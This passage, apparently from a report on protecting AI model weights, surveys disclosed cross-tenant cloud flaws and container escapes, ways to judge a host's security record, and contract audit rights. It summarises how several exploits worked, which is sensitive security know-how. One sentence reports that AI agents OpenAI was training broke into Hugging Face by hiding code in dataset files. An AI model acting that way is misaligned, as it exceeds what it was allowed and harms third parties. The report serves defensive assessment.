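The machine belonged to the DB Gateway, which handles queries for many customers whose databases are stored elsewhere. To open a database, the gateway first fetched the account's primary key, which allows its holder to read and change all the account's data. It fetched these keys using a signing key, which the researchers reached through credentials they found on the gateway's machines. The signing key, which Wiz named the Cosmos Master Key, worked for every Cosmos DB account in every region, and an attacker could have used it over the public internet.

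The master key also opened the Config Store, a directory of all the accounts in a region, which Microsoft kept in Cosmos DB. A spy could have searched it for one organisation and copied only that organisation's databases, which would have attracted less attention than copying everything.

Customers who had isolated their databases from the public internet weren't protected, because the researchers controlled the gateway that enforced the isolation. Wiz thinks an attacker might also have been able to overwrite the isolation settings in the directory.

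A developer would normally keep weights in file storage, not in a database like Cosmos DB. But it can't dismiss a flaw in a service just because it has never used that service, since the cloud provider's own services may use it. Microsoft stores data in Cosmos DB for Teams, Copilot and Entra ID, the system that checks who is logging in to Azure, and Wiz says that these databases were potentially exposed. Wiz did not show that an attacker could have gone from Entra ID's data to customers' files.

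Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025. Microsoft acknowledged it the same day and blocked the way in on 22 November, but didn't finish removing the master key until July 2026. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* quotes engineers who thought the delay was reasonable. The gateway used the key to open customers' accounts, so Microsoft had to rebuild the way the service handled credentials while customers kept using it. Until the key was removed, anyone who found another way into the gateway might have reached it. Microsoft says it ran extensive penetration tests for similar routes and found none.

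Microsoft also says it reviewed its access logs, found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests, and concluded that nobody had accessed customer data. As InfoQ points out, neither company has said when the flaw first appeared or what period the logs covered. If the flaw had existed for three years and the logs went back only one, the review could not have detected access during the first two. A customer can ask Microsoft for both dates. InfoQ found no public advisory from Microsoft, although the company had issued them for earlier flaws in the same service.

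### Two earlier flaws in Azure databases

Wiz had broken into Cosmos DB before, through ChaosDB, a vulnerability it disclosed in August 2021. Microsoft had added a notebook feature that let customers run code beside their data, and had switched it on automatically without making this clear to them. *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* (2021) says that a chain of faulty settings let Wiz's researchers gain extra rights on the notebook's machine and then reach Microsoft's internal network.

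They collected 25 secrets there. In less than a week, they used six of them to log in as administrators to more than 100 of the panels that Microsoft used to manage the service. From a panel, they could get the login tokens of every account in that cluster. They believed they could have come close to taking over the whole service. The secrets still worked over the internet without the notebook. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its side within 48 hours of the report, but customers also had to take some steps to be fully safe.

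CosmosEscape started from a different feature four years later, but it also produced a credential that opened other customers' accounts. A host can fix a bug without changing the design that made it so serious. After any cross-tenant flaw, a buyer should therefore ask whether the host looked for other credentials of the same kind.

The second flaw, ExtraReplica, was in Azure's version of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. Wiz reported it in January 2022. A bug in Microsoft's changes to the program let the researchers run commands on the machine that held their own database. From there they could connect to a database in another account, even one whose firewall was set to refuse all connections, though they still needed a login.

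The researchers got in through an account that Azure used to copy databases for backup. The account required a digital certificate for a particular Microsoft web address, but the check ignored anything after the expected text. The researchers bought a certificate for an address that began with that text and ended in their own company's domain. They tested the certificate on a database they owned in a separate account and got full read access.

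Exploiting this flaw required no master key, but it didn't affect customers who had chosen a private network when they set up the database. The public option was the default, and customers couldn't change their choice afterwards. Private networks can protect customers from some flaws, but they failed against CosmosEscape, so a developer shouldn't rely on them alone.

### Tokens that worked in every Entra ID tenant

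Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* describes a flaw in Entra ID that could be exploited without running code on Microsoft's machines. Each organisation that uses Entra ID has its own tenant, a separate directory of users and permissions. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to communicate with one another on a user's behalf. A service that held one could act as any user it specified for up to 24 hours without contacting Entra ID again.

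In July 2025, while preparing conference talks, Mollema was testing an actor token from a private test tenant. Mollema put the ID of a different test tenant into a request, expecting a refusal, but got an error about an unknown user, which meant the system had accepted the token. An old interface for managing Entra ID wasn't properly checking which tenant a token came from.

An outside attacker would have needed an organisation's tenant number, which is public, and the internal number of one of its users. Microsoft assigned user numbers in sequence, and Mollema estimates that guessing a valid one would have taken minutes to hours. The attacker could then have looked up a global administrator, the most powerful kind of user, and acted as that person. Global administrators can give themselves rights over everything their organisation runs in Azure. For an AI developer, that would include the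 storage holding its model weights and any decryption keys it keeps in Azure.

The victim would have had little chance of noticing. Nobody logged the creation of actor tokens, and the old interface kept no record of what people read through it. Changes usually left an entry in the victim's log under a real administrator's name, but the entry paired the administrator's login with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for this pattern, but defenders had no reason to look for it before they knew about the flaw. Customers couldn't have prevented the attack either, because their rules restricting logins didn't apply to these tokens.

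Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it and found no sign of abuse in its own records. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the public entry for the flaw, rates it 10, the maximum severity. Practical 365 notes that the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's programme to improve its security. The Storm-0558 intruders had exploited a similar weakness in Microsoft's email service in 2023.

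Azure's government clouds sign tokens with their own keys, so Mollema thinks an attacker on the public cloud probably couldn't have reached them. Mollema suspects that one tenant of a government cloud could have attacked another in the same cloud, but had no way to test this. The separate keys would not have protected a developer in a commercial region.

### Amazon's services and their powers in customers' accounts

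AWS customers often let an AWS service act inside their accounts by creating a role, which is a set of permissions, and allowing the service to use it. Researchers have twice found ways to misuse this arrangement.

AWS Glue collects and prepares data for analysis. Researchers at Orca Security found that they could use a feature of Glue to obtain credentials for the account where AWS runs the service. Another error in Glue's internal settings made them administrators of the service for a whole region. They could then take on the roles that customers had created for Glue, and every Glue customer has at least one. Orca tested this only on its own accounts. AWS had a partial fix in place everywhere by the next morning and a full one a few days later.

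The other flaw was in AppSync, which developers use to build interfaces to their data. Datadog's *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) explains that AppSync was supposed to refuse any request that named a role in another customer's account. But the check recognised the field containing the role only if the field's name was capitalised in the usual way, while the rest of the service accepted any capitalisation. By changing the capitals, the researchers could make AppSync take on another customer's role. Security engineers call a service tricked in this way a confused deputy.

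An attacker using AppSync would have gained only the permissions in the stolen role, so a customer that had let the service read a single table would have exposed only that table. The attack would have been harder to detect, because the victim's logs would have shown the requests coming from AppSync, as usual. Datadog suggests looking for requests that the role had never made before, or for many refused requests as an attacker guesses what the role allows. AWS fixed the flaw five days after the report.

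A more recent case threatened the AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes how its researchers took control of the public code repository for a software library that the Console uses. AWS's automatic build system was supposed to test contributions only from approved users, identified by their account numbers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But it also accepted any longer number that contained an approved one.

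GitHub assigns account numbers in order, about 200,000 a day. A particular six-digit ending comes up once in every million numbers, or about every five days. The researchers prepared 200 new accounts, waited for the right moment and registered them all at once to get the number they wanted. They then submitted a genuine improvement containing hidden code that stole the build system's credentials, which gave them administrator access to the repository.

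The researchers stopped there and reported the problem, so they didn't prove that they could have put malicious code into the Console. Such code could have run in the browsers of a developer's administrators while they were logged in. AWS fixed the filter within 48 hours of the report in August 2025 and says, based on its logs, that no one else had used the flaw. A cloud's customers also share the software that the host's engineers build, and a buyer who asks only about the isolation between virtual machines will miss this risk.

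### One store for every customer's logs at Google

Apigee is a Google service that passes requests between a company's users and its systems. Google puts each Apigee customer's machines in a separate project, and Amiad's *GatewayToHeaven* shows how an attacker could have escaped from one of these projects.

Amiad configured Apigee to send a request to an internal address where Google's machines collect their own temporary credentials. The credentials it returned gave access to the disks in Amiad's project. From files on one disk, Amiad learned that a second program in the project, which processed usage data, loaded its code from a folder Amiad could now change. Amiad replaced the code, then flooded the program with fake data so that Google's system would start another copy running the altered code. This gave Amiad the credentials of a second account, which could access a store shared by all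 Apigee customers.

The store held details of requests to many unrelated companies. Some records contained users' access tokens in readable form, which an attacker could have used to impersonate the users. The second account could also write to the store. Amiad didn't try writing to it, to avoid damaging Google's systems, but Google classed the flaw as allowing both reading and writing.

Google found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw. If someone had, companies that kept secrets out of web addresses would have exposed less, because the store recorded addresses but not the main body of a request, as Amiad explains in *Preemptively Mitigating Cross-Tenant Vulnerabilities*. Customers could also have switched off the analytics feature or run Apigee on their own machines, which didn't use the shared store. Developers can take similar precautions with anything a host logs about their models.

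Apigee has since had another flaw of this type. *CVE-2026-12879 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that a logged-in attacker could have extracted other tenants' data until Google fixed the service on 12 June 2026.

### Reading a neighbour's memory through the processor

Separate virtual machines don't always keep tenants apart, because the machines may run on the same processor. In 2025 Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues in Amsterdam and Birmingham showed in *Rain* that one virtual machine on Google Cloud could read the memory of another. They call the attack L1TF Reloaded.

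To save time, processors guess which instructions come next and start on them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it fetched can stay briefly in a small, fast memory called a cache. L1TF, a flaw in older Intel processors disclosed in 2018, lets a virtual machine read whatever is in the cache nearest the processor core. Cloud providers responded by clearing that cache before a customer's machine runs and never letting two customers share a core at the same time.

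The hypervisor, the software that divides a computer into virtual machines, still shares the core with its customers. Hertogh and colleagues found a common piece of code in the hypervisor that would fetch any data they chose when they made the processor guess wrong. Engineers had considered such code harmless because it fetches the data without passing it on. But while one half of a core ran this code, the researchers used L1TF on the other half to read the data from the cache. The defences failed because each addressed only one of the two faults, and the attack combined them.

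The attackers needed no prior knowledge of Google's software or of the victim. On average they took 15 hours to find and copy the private key of a web server in another virtual machine, and they spent most of that time finding the key in memory. *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) gives a copying speed of about one byte a second. At that speed, copying two terabytes of weights would take more than 60,000 years, but copying a typical 32-byte encryption key would take about half a minute once the attacker had located it. The attack is therefore too slow to copy weights directly, but it is a practical way to steal the key to a stored copy if that key is in the memory of a vulnerable machine.

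On AWS, the same attack exposed some of the host's own data but nothing sensitive from other customers. AWS had removed customers' memory from its hypervisor's view, so the code that the attack triggered had nothing sensitive to fetch. Saidi confirms for AWS, in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, that customers' data on its Nitro System was not at risk. This is the clearest comparison between hosts among the cases here, because the same team used the same method on both. It also supports choosing defences that remove a whole type of target over ones that block a single known attack.

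The researchers attacked only their own virtual machines, on computers they had rented for their sole use. Both companies confirmed that their shared computers run the same hardware and software as the rented ones. A real attacker would also have to share a computer with the victim, and that computer would need an old enough processor. Both companies have since patched the code, and Google has added a deeper defence. Google paid the team more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given.

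Neither company's systems detected the attack, which is the most worrying result for anyone relying on a host's monitoring. Versions of the attack ran on their clouds for weeks, and the researchers had told both companies which machines they would attack and when.

### What a customer could have done

In seven of the nine cases, the host blocked the attack within five days of the report. Customers could rarely block the attacks themselves. Where the researchers didn't discuss detection, the table's entry for it is based on how the attack worked.

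| Flaw | What the tenants shared | Could a customer have noticed? | Could a customer have limited the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB | Internal credentials and management panels | Unlikely; an attacker would have had valid logins | No, according to Wiz |
| Glue | The account that runs the service | Unclear | Partly, by giving Glue's role few permissions |
| ExtraReplica | An internal network and a faulty login check | Unclear | Yes, by choosing a private network |
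| AppSync | A service trusted in customers' accounts | Only from unusual requests | Partly, by giving AppSync's role few permissions |
| Entra ID | An old management interface | Some changes, but not reading | Hardly; no login rule applied |
| CodeBreach | Software behind the AWS Console | Unclear | Hardly; AWS supplies the Console |
| GatewayToHeaven | A store for logs and usage data | Unlikely; the data was in Google's store | Partly, by sending it less data |
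| L1TF Reloaded | A processor core and the hypervisor | Unlikely; neither host noticed | Yes, by renting whole computers |
| CosmosEscape | A key to every account | Unlikely; an attacker would have used the account's own key | Only by encrypting data before storing it |

For stored weights, the measure in the last row is the most useful, provided that the developer keeps the key outside the host's systems.

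A developer could avoid cross-tenant flaws by buying its own machines, but it might not be safer. One engineer quoted by InfoQ argued that the software companies would run themselves is just as faulty, and that most of them update it less reliably than a large cloud does. Wiz made a similar point about ChaosDB, which Microsoft could fix for all customers at once. Another engineer replied that a company's own data centre doesn't usually expose its management systems to the internet or share them with other customers. Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on how good the developer's own security team is. A small company would probably be less safe running its own machines. A developer with a strong team could gain a lot from machines that no one else uses, whether it buys them or rents them whole.

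### Certified scope and the assessors

Outside researchers reported all nine flaws. This can't show how often assessors miss such flaws, because a host that fixes a flaw found by its own staff or assessors has little reason to publish it. But the nine flaws remained after whatever assessments these services had been through.

The researchers mostly don't say which certifications covered the flawed services. Orca Security says that Glue falls within AWS's compliance programme for HIPAA, the US law on health data, but that isn't a FedRAMP certification or a SOC 2 report. To find out, a buyer would need the host's list of services in scope from when the flaw existed.

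Even a service on the list may have had parts that nobody examined. For Cosmos DB, the list could show only the name of the database, but the flaw involved a query engine, a gateway and a key inside the service. An assessor could have confirmed that Microsoft restricted staff access to keys and encrypted customers' data, and still not have checked whether one key opened every account.

Few people made these discoveries. Mollema is a single researcher, and Wiz credits six with CosmosEscape. By headcount they fall in RAND's OC2 and OC3 grades, though their skill is far above average and nobody knows how many others searched and found nothing. An OC4 operation would have far more people and would keep its findings secret.

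InfoQ suggests asking which shared services keep credentials that work for more than one customer, and what it would take to remove them. A good answer would list the credentials, the machines that can use them and the customers each credential covers. Wiz recommends asking for documents on how each service separates its customers, because in 2022 it found that hosts published these for only a few services. If the host can't produce them for the services that will hold the weights or the keys, its assessor may not have seen them either.

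## Flaws in services that run AI models, and how to weigh a host's record

The flaws at the large clouds were in databases, login systems and other general services. A developer's weights may also sit on a service built to run AI models, and researchers have broken out of several of these too. Some of those attacks took far less skill than the ones on Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### Why these services are exposed

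AI services often have to let customers run their own code, which a database service can try to prevent. Customers upload containers with their own programs inside, and some common formats for saved models can hold code that runs when the service opens the file. Datasets can carry code too, and in July 2026 attackers got into Hugging Face through its dataset processing by hiding code in the datasets' description files. Nanos and colleagues write that the attackers were AI agents OpenAI was training.

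Hostile code running in a container is close to other customers' work because the containers on a machine share an operating system and a driver (the software that controls the AI chips), and may share the chips too. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack through the graphics card that can give an attacker control of the whole computer and also threatens the AI models running on the card.

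Separating customers properly takes time, and hosts are under pressure to deliver chips quickly. One provider that Nanos and colleagues tested had left out a key that stops outsiders from changing its network equipment's settings. The provider blamed the rush to get the machines ready for the testers.

Researchers at Wiz investigated three AI services in 2024. At Hugging Face, they uploaded a model that ran their code when the service loaded it. At Replicate, which runs models that customers package as containers, the researchers could have read and altered other customers' requests and answers. At SAP AI Core, they started from an ordinary training job and reached other customers' private files and cloud credentials.

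### NVIDIAScape

A container can't normally use an AI chip on its own. On many AI clouds, a program called the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects the container to the chip at startup, and it needs full control of the machine to do so.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* (2025) explains how a customer could take over this program. The toolkit accepted settings from the container image, the package a customer supplies. One setting could make the toolkit load extra code from the same image and run it with the toolkit's own privileges. Building such an image took three lines of instructions. An attacker could have stolen or altered the models and data of every other customer on the machine.

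Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the public entry for the flaw, includes a US government assessment from 18 July that listed no known attacks.

Slides that Wiz's researchers presented at the 2025 Black Hat security conference describe an earlier flaw in the same toolkit, which let a customer open the machine's own file system from inside a container. Wiz says it used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that contestants hacked the toolkit again at Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, but gives no technical details.

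A fix protects only the hosts that install it. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues found that NVIDIAScape, the flaw that let their test program out of its container, still worked at several providers nine to twelve months after NVIDIA had fixed it. They didn't try to break out of the surrounding virtual machine, so the test can't show how well the virtual machine would have held.

### PwnEscape

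In August 2026 Vercel, a cloud company, offered prizes totalling $1 million to researchers who could break the isolation of its Sandbox service, which runs untrusted code. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Vercel puts each customer's container in its own small virtual machine and treats only the virtual machine as a security boundary. Vercel assumes any code inside is hostile.

Within three days, a team at the security firm pwn.ai found a way across the boundary, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the code. *PwnEscape* (Yibelo, 2026) traces the flaw to the networking code in Linux, the operating system underneath the virtual machines. A packet of data carries a checksum, a number used to detect errors. Linux can leave the checksum blank and attach a note of where to write it later. The physical machine accepted these notes from virtual machines but acted on them only after checking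 the packet's header. A misleading note could therefore make it overwrite a header it had already approved.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that on Vercel's live service, each packet the team sent from a virtual machine could leak about 32 bytes of the physical machine's memory, enough for a typical encryption key. The leak could continue for as long as the virtual machine kept sending. On its own laboratory machines, set up to match Vercel's, the team used two packets to crash a machine and every sandbox on it, and also took full control of a machine. In November, Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* (2026) described a takeover through Firecracker, the software that runs Vercel's virtual machines. The attacking virtual machine kept working normally afterwards.

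Vercel said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading customers' files or secrets, and there is no sign of a real attack. But the flaw was in Linux, not in Vercel's configuration, so it affected other hosts too. Vercel warned those it identified. The first repair was deliberately partial. It added a check at five places in the networking code, and its author called it "defence in depth". A buyer can ask a host whether it has installed this repair on every machine and what else it has done about the flaw.

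Virtual machines are still a much stronger barrier than containers alone. NVIDIAScape took three lines of code, while PwnEscape took a skilled team, an advanced AI model and a previously unknown flaw. RAND would expect an OC4 operation to have all of these. A developer that rents whole machines and runs nobody else's code on them faces little risk from PwnEscape on those machines, but the host may still run its own management tools on shared machines.

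### What testers reached at AI-chip hosts

In their tests for SemiAnalysis, Nanos and colleagues looked for outdated software and faulty settings, with help from AI models. They developed no new attacks, and some of the flaws they used had been public for more than three years, so an OC2 attacker could do much the same.

One provider gave customers a dashboard for monitoring their machines. It was supposed to show each customer only its own data, but it used a key that gave access to every customer's records. The testers could see how busy other customers' chips were, how full their storage was and what they had named their projects. The customers included banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. This information would not let a spy copy a model, but it could help the spy find the machines that hold it.

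Another provider's customers shared machines and the systems that controlled them. The provider's software was more than two years out of date, and anyone on the internet could contact the program that managed each machine. The testers found three possible routes from one customer to another and built a working attack for one in an afternoon. They tried it only on a second account that the provider had set up for them. Another customer on the same machines was a prominent company that sells answers from AI models. An attacker could have read requests from that company's users and might have been able to change the answers they received. Altered answers are dangerous when an AI agent runs the commands in them.

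The provider had used open-source software from vCluster to divide the machines. In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional*, vCluster (2026) replied that the provider had set up the software contrary to the documentation and explicit recommendations. Nanos and colleagues agree. A host can separate its customers badly even when the products it uses are sound.

The high-speed networks that link AI chips had similar problems. On one, the testers could list 532 machines and connection points, some belonging to other customers. On another, they could see 80 machines but couldn't get their own four to contact one another.

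### What the ClusterMAX ratings measure

SemiAnalysis also publishes ClusterMAX, the best-known independent rating of companies that rent out AI chips. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviews 77 providers and draws on interviews with more than 200 of their users. Only 19 earned one of the four medals. CoreWeave and Nebius hold the highest, Platinum. Oracle and Google Cloud hold Gold, while Microsoft Azure dropped to Silver.

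A medal reflects ten categories, including price, speed and support, so it shouldn't be read as a security grade. The reasons given in the summary for Nebius's promotion are its ability to charge premium prices and its strong business decisions. The rating also covers clusters that the host manages, whereas leading developers usually rent bare metal and manage it themselves. A buyer should ask for the security results alone, with the date and the exact environment tested. The environment matters because, in the earlier security tests, Azure passed some software checks in one environment but failed a check on its chip driver in another.

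Hosts provide the test machines, so a host could prepare an unusually good cluster for the test. SemiAnalysis also sells research and consulting to the industry it rates. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) state in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that clients' payments have no connection with the ratings. Suppliers also have an interest in the criteria. vCluster advertises that providers using its product "arrive at an evaluation with the hardest security criterion already met".

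Even so, these tests are some of the best public evidence about neoclouds, because the testers tried to reach other customers instead of reading policies. They withheld the names of most hosts with serious flaws, but a buyer can ask a host whether it took part, what the testers found and who confirmed the repairs. SemiAnalysis also offers a free program that takes a few minutes to compare the software on a rented cluster with the oldest versions that are still safe.

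### Why cloud flaws often have no number

A buyer might start by searching for the host's name in the CVE list, the main public register of software flaws, but the list works best for software that customers install themselves. Each numbered entry lists the faulty versions, so customers know what to update. If a host fixes its own service for everyone at once, customers may have nothing to install, and the host has less reason to request a number.

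Sometimes customers do need to act, though. In 2021 Wiz found that Amazon's default permissions for four AWS services let other customers read or write data they shouldn't have been able to reach. Amazon corrected the defaults, but changing existing customers' settings could have broken their systems, so it emailed them instructions instead. Wiz says customers often leave such problems unfixed because the email reaches the wrong person or gets lost among other alerts.

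Hosts have since issued CVE numbers for some flaws in their own services, including the ones in Entra ID and Apigee. But searching CVE entries for a host's name still misses many flaws. The entries for NVIDIAScape and PwnEscape are filed under NVIDIA's toolkit and Linux, not the hosts that ran them. A host's own mistake, such as a key that opens every customer's dashboard, may never get an entry.

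The Open Cloud Vulnerability Database is meant to fill this gap. Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database* describes it as an open project to list all publicly known cloud flaws and providers' security mistakes, along with the steps customers can take to detect or prevent them. The project grew out of a list by security researcher Scott Piper and opened in June 2022. Anyone can propose an entry. Each entry needs public references and a severity estimate, and the maintainers review it, usually within a few days.

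Wiz originally proposed that cloud providers themselves report flaws to such a database. The existing one depends on outside contributors, so it leaves out flaws that hosts fixed quietly and probably has little on small hosts. A buyer can use it to find past cases at a large cloud, but should then read the original reports.

### Grading the separation with PEACH

Wiz also publishes PEACH, a method for judging how well a service separates its customers, based on five factors: privilege, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene. Wiz's *Case Study* (2023) applies PEACH to ChaosDB, the 2021 flaw in Microsoft's Cosmos DB. Wiz found a gap under every factor, even though each customer's notebook ran in a container inside a virtual machine, which looks like strong separation. The last column below adapts the factors to a service that holds weights.

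| Factor | Gap in Cosmos DB | Question for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A customer's virtual machine could get a shared administrator certificate | What could an attacker do after taking over one customer's machine? |
| Encryption | One shared key protected many customers' access keys | Which of our keys do other customers' data also depend on? |
| Authentication | A management server accepted certificates that visitors had made themselves | How do internal services check who is contacting them? |
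| Connectivity | The network limits were inside the container, where the customer could remove them | Which internal systems can a customer's machine contact, and where do you enforce the limits? |
| Hygiene | A customer could reach unrelated keys and certificates | What secrets, logs and tools remain within a customer's reach? |

Wiz could fill in the middle column because its researchers had broken in, but it still calls the result its best understanding. A buyer that can't test the host's answers has to rely on them. PEACH is most useful for showing which answers are missing. For example, a host that says only "every customer has its own virtual machine" has described the barrier but not addressed any of the five factors.

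### Why counting flaws misleads

The number of published flaws depends on how many a host has and on how hard people look. Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* (2025) reports on a contest with $320,000 in rewards, where researchers attacked widely used cloud software. In two days they broke in on 85% of their live attempts and produced an unusually large number of new CVE entries, though the software was no weaker than it had been the week before.

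Nanos and colleagues found a similar effect in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations an AI model that is good at finding flaws. The number of flaws members published rose significantly compared with other organisations, probably because members were searching harder. Nanos and colleagues note that members may also publish more to advertise their membership.

Rewards for reporting flaws affect which hosts researchers study. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious flaws, and Nanos and colleagues consider Amazon and Oracle much less generous. Almost no neoclouds pay anything. Vercel's challenge produced one critical finding, but a buyer who counted it against Vercel would penalise the company for inviting researchers to look for flaws.

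Wiz found many of the best-known cloud flaws and has commercial interests in them. It sells software for detecting such problems, and in its NVIDIAScape report it tells customers how to use that software to find affected machines. It is also owned by Google, which competes with Microsoft and Amazon (The Hacker News, 2025). There is good evidence that the flaws were real, since the companies concerned fixed them. But Wiz chooses where to look and how dramatically to describe what it finds. A lack of Wiz reports about Google Cloud would therefore be weak evidence that Google's services are safer.

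A clean record at a host that few people study is weaker still. Suppose that a buyer thinks a neocloud is equally likely to separate its customers well or badly. Few researchers look at it, so the chance of a published flaw in any year is 2% if the separation is good and 10% if it is bad. After a year without one, the chance that the separation is bad is

> 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.98) ≈ 48%

A buyer learns almost nothing from a year without published flaws at a host that few researchers study. At a large cloud that many researchers study, the chance of a published flaw in a year might be 40% if the separation between customers is good and 90% if it is bad. A clean year would then cut the probability of bad separation from 50% to about 14%. Before giving a host credit for a clean record, a buyer should ask whether it lets outsiders test the separation between customers, whether it promises not to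 sue them, and how many reports it receives.

### Measures that mean more than a count

What a host did about each flaw is better evidence than the number of flaws.

| Measure | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of one design fault | The host searched for similar faults after the first and removed them | Another flaw exposes the same kind of powerful key |
| Time to full repair | The host blocked the attack in days and removed the cause by a stated date | It blocked the known route but left the cause in place with no date |
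| Customers exposed by one key | One | All of them |
| Depth of the log search | The logs cover the whole life of the flaw and would have shown the attack | The host gives no dates, or didn't log the relevant actions |
| Candour | A public account of the cause, the period and the limits of the investigation | A statement that no customer was affected, without the evidence |

Repeated breaks into the same product need careful interpretation, because researchers often return to products they know well. Wiz's second break into Cosmos DB partly reflects its experience with the first, but the repeat still counts against the design.

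Repair times are comparable only if they are measured between the same points. For a flaw in a host's own service, the time can run from the researcher's report until the host has removed the cause. For a flaw in someone else's software, it should run from the release of the fix until the host has installed it on every machine. With NVIDIAScape, for example, NVIDIA took 59 days to publish its bulletin, and some hosts then took at least nine months more to install the fix. A long repair can be reasonable, as it arguably was for CosmosEscape, but the host should be able to describe how it protected customers in the meantime.

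To judge a log search, the buyer needs to know when the flaw first appeared and how far back the logs went. The accounts of CosmosEscape give neither date. The host should also explain how it would have recognised an attack, since a thief with a valid key can look like an ordinary user.

Candour is the hardest of these to judge from outside, but a host's dealings with researchers give some indication of it. After SemiAnalysis published an earlier finding, the provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or soften a sentence, partly because the wording might harm the brand. The provider said its engineers had already fixed the problem. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test. Vercel, by contrast, published the results of its challenge. According to Yibelo, the company also moved quickly to protect its customers and researched the flaw itself.

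None of these measures is enough alone. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products that isolate AI-written code on six measures, including past CVEs, repair speed and how much of the underlying system the code could reach, and concluded that no single measure could support a comparison. The broad types of isolation, such as containers and small virtual machines, differed clearly in design, but products of the same type did not. A buyer can therefore first rule out hosts with an unsuitable type of isolation, then choose among the rest by their records.

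The public record also leaves out any flaws that only the host's own staff and paid testers found. Under a confidentiality agreement, a developer can ask the host to list every cross-tenant flaw from the past three years in the services that will hold the developer's weights or keys, and to give the five measures for each. If a large host reports no such flaws, it should explain how it searched for them.

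## Negotiating the right to audit a host

A host doesn't have to answer a developer's questions about its flaws, staff or logs unless a contract obliges it to. A developer that wants answers therefore needs to negotiate audit rights before it signs, because afterwards the host has little reason to grant them.

### What an audit right can contain

A clause headed "audit" might give the customer anything from a yearly copy of a SOC 2 report to a week in the server hall. The main things to ask for are:

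| Right | What the developer gains | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Full assessment reports, penetration test results, risk assessments | The host decides what to write down |
| Interviews | Answers from the engineers who run the storage, keys and network | The host may offer only its compliance staff |
| On-site inspection | A look at the doors, cameras, racks and disposal of disks | The host has notice and can prepare |
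| Logs of staff access | A record of each time the host's staff touched the developer's machines | The logs cover only what the host records |
| Source code | A chance to look for flaws in the software that separates tenants | The software in use may differ from the code on show |
| Notice of incidents | Time to change keys, move the weights or investigate | The clock may start only when the host has confirmed a breach |
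| Duty to repair | A deadline for fixing what an audit finds | The host may dispute that a finding is a fault |
| Right to leave | An exit without penalty, and deletion of the weights | It is of little use without another host ready |

The right to see access logs probably does the most to protect model weights. An inspection covers a few days that the host knew about in advance, while a live feed of the logs also shows staff access on nights and weekends. The developer can compare the feed with its own support requests and ask about any access that matches none of them.

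A developer should also have the contract's deadline for reporting incidents run from when the host first suspects a breach. Fireworks took 15 days after the second intrusion in October to confirm to Notion which data was affected.

### What the large clouds' standard terms offer

Under their published standard terms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google answer most audit requests with reports from auditors they have hired. Their most detailed audit clauses are in data protection addenda, which they wrote largely to satisfy European privacy law.

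Under Amazon's addendum, a customer exercises any audit right it has under privacy law by instructing AWS to carry out its usual outside audit. AWS chooses and pays the auditor, and the customer can get a confidential copy of the report. The customer can ask for a different kind of audit and may end the contract if AWS refuses.

Microsoft also offers reports first, but allows a further audit if the reports can't reasonably meet the customer's legal requirements. Microsoft and the customer must first agree on the audit's scope, timing, evidence and fees. Google lets a customer or an independent auditor inspect its compliance where privacy law requires this. Google can charge for the work and can object to an auditor that is unqualified or a competitor.

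All three sets of terms tie the audit right to privacy law, which protects personal data. Model weights are usually a trade secret, so the standard clauses may give a developer no right to inspect the systems that hold the weights. The companies revise these terms often, so a buyer should check the current wording.

### Why hosts resist inspection

Hosts have some good reasons to refuse an audit. An inspector might learn who else rents the machines or see their data, and the host has promised those tenants confidentiality too. A detailed diagram of the management plane would help a spy as much as an auditor, and each copy increases the risk of theft. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell AI models of their own, so the customer requesting the audit may be a competitor.

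The number of customers is a further obstacle. If 10,000 customers each had the right to one two-day visit a year, the host would have to supervise 20,000 days of visits. Over 250 working days, that is about 80 groups of visitors a day, each a risk to the other tenants. The host can avoid this by giving every customer the same audit report.

These reasons weigh against giving every customer an inspection right, but they are much weaker for the few tenants whose data could attract an OC4 operation, and weaker still if the developer rents whole machines or a whole building.

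### What European banks can demand

European banks no longer have to negotiate a basic audit right. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires one in contracts for outside technology services that support a firm's critical or important functions. The contract must give the firm, any auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and let them copy relevant documents on site. It must also cover where the provider stores and processes data, its help during incidents, the firm's right to terminate, and a transition period long enough to move elsewhere. The provider must also agree to take part in certain simulated attacks.

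The right has some limits. If an audit would affect other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. Firms can also use certifications and the provider's own audit reports, but for critical functions they are not allowed to rely on these alone over time. A bank can therefore accept a report for convenience and still insist on an inspection, whereas a customer on standard cloud terms normally gets only the report.

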